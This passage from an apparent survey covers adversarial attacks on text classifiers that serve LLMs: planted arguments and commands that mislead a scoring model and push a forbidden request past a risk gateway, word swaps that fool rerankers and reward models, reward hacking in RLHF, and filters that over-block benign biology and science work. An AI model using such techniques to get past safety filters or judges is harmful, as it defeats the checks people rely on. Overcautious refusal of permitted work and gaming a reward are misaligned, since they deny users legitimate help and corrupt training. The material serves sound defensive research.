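| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 55.0% to 96.0% |
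| Command to give a wrong answer | 92.0% | 52.8% to 89.7% |

The classic attacks did poorly. Editing characters worked better than substituting synonyms, unlike on the exam questions, but the character attack could use 1,024 queries per question, compared with 256 for the synonym attack. Successful character attacks needed a median of 578 queries, while successful arguments and commands needed about 24.

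In one customer support question, a user asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make in a day, and the correct topic is "limit". Typos, synonyms and a paraphrase left Jev fully confident in that answer. After the attack added an argument that the question was about the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. The argument contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for planted commands would miss it.

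Jev fails to detect that an added argument is bad, much as the reading systems that Jia and Liang studied in 2017 failed to detect that an added sentence was irrelevant. For these models, added text is much more dangerous than small changes to existing text, which is a problem for any service that lets strangers write part of the input.

Attacks can still cause errors when a system acts only on confident answers. With a minimum confidence of 0.8, the attacks lowered confidence below the limit for 41.3% of the answers that had been correct and confident, so a person would have to handle them. Of the answers that stayed above the limit, 23.5% were wrong. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues used an open-source gateway that has Jev score each user's message for risk and blocks any message scoring 2 or more. Adding an argument lowered the score of one forbidden request from 2.5 to about 1.8,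 so the gateway let it through.

The evidence has two weak points. First, language models did most of the checking, and an argument that one model accepts might also mislead the model that reviews it. Second, 586 of the 862 reference answers came from Jev's own stable answers. Three other language model agents agreed with nearly all of these, but Jev's 92.9% accuracy before the attacks still partly compares Jev with itself. Neither point changes the ranking much, because the gap between synonyms and arguments is so large.

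The results for the eight public models don't show that larger models resist attack better. Two of the most easily fooled overall have about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, at 51.7% and 51.0%, but the next, at 45.5%, has 9 billion. The models' designs differ too much to isolate the effect of size. Hu and colleagues also compared two pairs of related models to test whether reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, made them more robust. It had no effect in one pair. In the other, the newer model, which had also learned to reason before answering, followed planted commands more often.

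Most of the other models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026. The ChatGPT test used a version from February 2023, Pythia dates from the same year, and Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o all came out in 2024. Hu and colleagues used a much newer general model, GPT-6.1, to check altered texts but did not attack it. Typos and synonyms had little success against GPT-4o and Jev, so the best current models probably resist such edits at least as well. It is much less certain that they also resist bad arguments, because these still worked against models that already resisted misspellings.

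## Classifiers that filter, rank and score text for large language models (2022 to 2026)

A company that offers a chat model usually runs several other models around it. Some check requests and answers for harmful content, some choose the documents that the chat model reads, and others grade answers during training or testing. These models return a label or a number, as BERT classifiers do. Oddly worded text can mislead them in similar ways, and the damage depends on what the model is used for.

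| Job | What the model scores | What a wrong score causes | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation filter | A request or an answer, for harm | Harmful text gets through, or a harmless request gets no answer | Whoever wanted the harmful text; nobody gains from a false alarm |
| Retriever or reranker | A passage, for relevance to a query | The chat model reads an advertisement or a falsehood and may repeat it | Whoever wrote the passage |
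| Reward model | An answer, for quality | Training favours bad answers, so the chat model gives more of them | Usually nobody |
| Judge | An answer, for quality or harm | A test reports the wrong result | The developer of an overrated model or defence |

### Why rankers and reward models share a problem

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats attacks on retrievers, rerankers and reward models as one problem. A retriever turns the query and every passage in a collection into vectors, and scores each passage by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's. A reranker processes each of the retriever's top results together with the query and reorders them. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer to a given prompt.

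One reason is that the three learn in much the same way. A reward model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people chose and one that they rejected, and minimises

−log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where s is the score. If the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13. The retrievers and rerankers in the study learned from one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones with a version of the same formula.

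The other reason is that failure is easy to define. A tester only has to check whether an irrelevant passage outranks the relevant ones, or a rejected answer outscores the chosen one, without deciding what counts as harmful. Even so, researchers had mostly studied each application separately, and often tested a defence only against the attack it was designed for.

The study covered four families of attack:

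- Spelling edits insert, delete or swap letters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens with the ones that HotFlip's estimate favours.
- Masked-model swaps replace words with suggestions from ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, much as BAE did.
- Inserted text is either an unrelated sentence or a copy of the query.

The first three attacks alter an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer, and they succeed if the passage then ranks first or the answer outscores the chosen one. Likewise, a copied query succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to first place. The unrelated sentence is an advertisement added to a relevant passage or a chosen answer. Any rise in the score counts as a success, because an advertisement can't make a passage more relevant.

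These rules avoid asking whether an altered text kept its meaning, but they leave open whether the changes made it deserve a higher score. For the query "is caffeine an narcotic", 128 masked-model swaps lifted a passage about trees to the top of a reranker's list. The altered passage said that trees plant coffee in the brain and warned of "coffee poisoning". This is nonsense, but it is closer to the query than the original was. In another example, a rejected answer that complied with a hateful request outscored the refusal after swaps added a remark that racist content is illegal. Tamber and colleagues concede that some single masked-model swaps may be valid in context, so the success rates for that family of attacks are probably somewhat too high.

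### Which training carried over

The researchers trained a retriever built on BERT's base version, a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters and a reward model with 3 billion. For most attacks, they altered each training text x once, to x′, and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

The penalty has weight w and is zero unless the alteration raises the score. They also tried adding noise to the embeddings, similar to FreeLB, and training the model to give paraphrases the same score.

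Training against spelling edits also helped against both kinds of swap. It raised the average number of steps a gradient-guided attack needed against the reward model from 94 to 176. Training with embedding noise had a similar but usually weaker effect, and training on paraphrases helped little.

None of these methods reliably protected against inserted text. After training on spelling edits, the reranker gave a higher score to a passage with an unrelated sentence in 23.0% of cases, up from 21.1%. Training on inserted text cut this to 0.2%, but the reranker then became slightly easier to fool with edits. The reward model was an exception, since training on inserted text also made it harder to fool with edits and swaps.

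A final version of the training combined spelling edits, gradient-guided swaps, embedding noise and inserted text. The table shows attack success rates before and after this combined training at medium strength.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling edits | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
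| Masked-model swaps | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Unrelated sentence | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.32% | 2.33% → 0.03% |
| Copied query | 4.31% → 1.28% | 3.08% → 0.03% | – |

Ordinary performance changed little. The retriever and reranker improved slightly on standard search tests, and the reward model's average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

The high rates for edits and swaps are partly due to an unusually high query limit. Each attack could score 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 texts in all, whereas TextFooler averaged at most a few thousand queries. The combined training still made attacks take longer. Spelling edits against the reward model needed an average of 276 steps, up from 98.

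A weaker search would have made the defence look much better. With 64 texts per step and at most 128 steps, spelling edits succeeded 72.2% of the time against the ordinary retriever, but only 9.3% of the time against one trained hard to resist such edits. With the larger search, the rates were 99.7% and 78.0%.

The advantage of combining methods also depends on how strongly each one is applied. At its strongest setting, training on gradient-guided swaps alone protected the reward model better against all three kinds of edit than the medium-strength combination did. With that training, spelling edits succeeded 30.3% of the time and gradient-guided swaps 42.0%. But an unrelated sentence still raised the score in 1.04% of cases, compared with 0.03% for the combination, so the main benefit of combining methods is protection against more kinds of attack.

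### Three sizes of reward model

Tamber and colleagues also attacked Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of strong reward models trained on 26 million pairs of answers. As far as they knew, none of the models had undergone adversarial training.

| Attack success rate | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
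| Masked-model swaps | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The mid-sized model was the most robust to edits, and the largest was the most easily misled by an unrelated sentence. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger scorer is not necessarily safer.

*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models by changing their inputs in 28 ways that are meant to preserve meaning. One change, described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), converts the text to speech and back. Size again gave little protection, as large reward models lost about as much accuracy as small ones. Many models did worse than random guessing on the harsher changes. The ranking of the models also shifted, so the most accurate model on ordinary inputs was not always the most accurate on changed ones.

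### Reward hacking as an attack that training carries out

Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β × KL

where R(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. KL measures how far the chat model has moved from its starting version, and β sets the penalty for moving.

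This training is also a search for the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, a test on 1,000 answers would probably miss it, but a training run that samples 500,000 would encounter about 50 overrated answers. Each would make similar answers more likely. The chat model's scores then rise while its answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. An overrated answer is an adversarial example that nobody created deliberately. The KL penalty limits the search, but *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that reward hacking still occurs with it.

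Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, made the search deliberate. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that one reward model likes and another dislikes. It maximises

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

provided that R₁, the score from the model under attack, stays above the average for ordinary answers. Disagreement alone would not be enough, because both models might like an answer and differ only on how much. A large λ (they tried values from 8 to 12) pushes the search towards answers that the second model scores very low.

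The next table shows how often the attacked model preferred an answer that people considered worse. Four annotators judged 50 samples for each method.

| Reward model | Flaw it overlooked | TextFooler | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | The answer only repeats the prompt | 19.6% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 13.2% | 83.0% |
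| Nemotron, 340 billion | No punctuation | 17.9% | 78.9% |

Differences in test setup may explain why TextFooler scored low while word swaps succeeded in the later study by Tamber and colleagues. Bukharin and colleagues gave TextFooler at most 100 attempts per answer and counted a success only if the altered answer was worse than the one it beat, which is a difficult condition for an attack built to preserve meaning. Tamber and colleagues started with a rejected answer and let the search run much longer.

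### What more robust reward models changed

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each overrated answer with an ordinary one, labelled the ordinary one as better and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. A chat model trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, and it can't find flaws that both reward models share. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the pairs were too alike.

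Tamber and colleagues got a smaller but consistent benefit from their combined training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model with either an ordinary reward model or a more robust one, then used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the answers. With the medium-strength version and the larger of two KL penalties, answers from the robustly trained chat model won 46.1% of comparisons and lost 39.9%, and the rest were ties. That chat model also changed less from its starting version.

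The strongest training barely changed the reward model's accuracy on standard tests (67.1%, against 66.9% without it), yet a language model judge still rated the resulting chat model above the ordinary one. This suggests that robustness matters independently of accuracy on those tests, although the judge may share some of the reward models' biases.

### How developers train safety filters

A moderation filter decides whether each text complies with a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people train a classifier on thousands of examples labeled safe or unsafe. The classifier does not receive the policy, so it has to infer the rule from the examples and must be retrained when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead receive the policy along with the text and reason about how it applies. A games forum, for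 example, could change its rule about posts on cheating without retraining the model.

This flexibility does not guarantee high accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly in an internal test with several policies at once, while OpenAI's internal tool labelled 52.2% correctly. A text counts as correct only if the answer is right for every policy, so a model that was right 90% of the time on each of five independent policies would score only 59%. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat a model that reads the policy. The older approach therefore remains useful where the policy is stable and there are many labelled examples.

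Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computation. OpenAI first runs small classifiers that flag nearly all text in a sensitive area such as biology, then has the reasoning model review only the flagged text. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computation.

Anthropic trains its filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. According to its January 2026 post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

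The newer version works in two stages. A very simple classifier screens every exchange using numbers that the chat model has already computed while processing the text. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which looks at the request and answer together. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those, the system refuses 0.05% of harmless exchanges, or 500 in a million, and the stronger classifier runs on only a small part of the traffic. Anthropic measured a false refusal rate of 0.05% in a month of real use, with about 1% extra computation.

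Researchers have found ways to evade safety filters, although *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that over 1,700 hours of testing produced no attack that worked fully on all eight target questions.

### The price of a wide safety margin

A filter's threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed dangerous request does H times as much harm as a false refusal, blocking is the better choice whenever the probability of danger exceeds

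1 / (1 + H)

With H = 1,000 (an invented value), the filter should block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company deliberately set the filters on its Fable 5 model to catch many requests that were probably benign, with a much larger safety margin than in earlier launches. Blocked requests went to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

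The burden on particular users can be much heavier than an average like that suggests. A biologist may trigger the filter all day, even if it never affects people who want help with a cover letter. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests that triggered the filters, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced an updated biology filter, retrained on new data made from rules it had rewritten over several weeks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches away from Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly reached Fable 5, but professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still did not. The system card for Fable 5.1, a later version, describes a wider margin for cybersecurity.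 In it, Anthropic says the filters cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of its Opus 5 model.

OpenAI made a similar trade-off. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the cybersecurity safeguards on the company's largest model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It acknowledges that the safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

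Some requests don't fit a yes-or-no label, and better thresholds can't fix that. A general explanation of a biological process may be safe when detailed instructions would not be. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI therefore describes training the chat model to be as helpful as the safety policy allows, instead of classifying users' intentions as good or bad.

### Judges that measure the filters

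Researchers often use another classifier to count false refusals. XSTest, a common test, has 450 prompts, 250 of them safe. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses WildGuard, a moderation model, to label the answers to those 250 prompts, and defines the false refusal rate as the share labelled as refusals. If WildGuard's output lacks the expected wording, the scoring program counts the answer as "not a refusal", so a formatting error can make a model look more helpful than it is.

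*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared three automatic judges with people, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A judge with instructions written for false refusals scored 0.81, WildGuard scored 0.60, and a judge with general safety instructions scored 0.48. If chance agreement were 50%, they would have agreed with people on about 90%, 80% and 74% of answers, respectively.

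Harmful answers seem harder to judge than refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two judges from different model families largely agreed on false refusals but differed substantially on whether a model had complied with a harmful request.

Judges can also miss text that doesn't belong. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), an earlier paper by Tamber and Lin, found that language models sometimes rated passages as perfectly relevant even when they contained random, unrelated content. Tamber and colleagues later described a case in which GPT-5.1 gave the top relevance score to a medical passage that opened with a violent command. The passage still addressed the query, but they would have preferred a refusal or the second-highest score.

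Whether an attack appears to work can depend on the judge. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the 70-billion-parameter reward model, their success rate was 83% as judged by people, 71% by the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 24% by Llama 405B.
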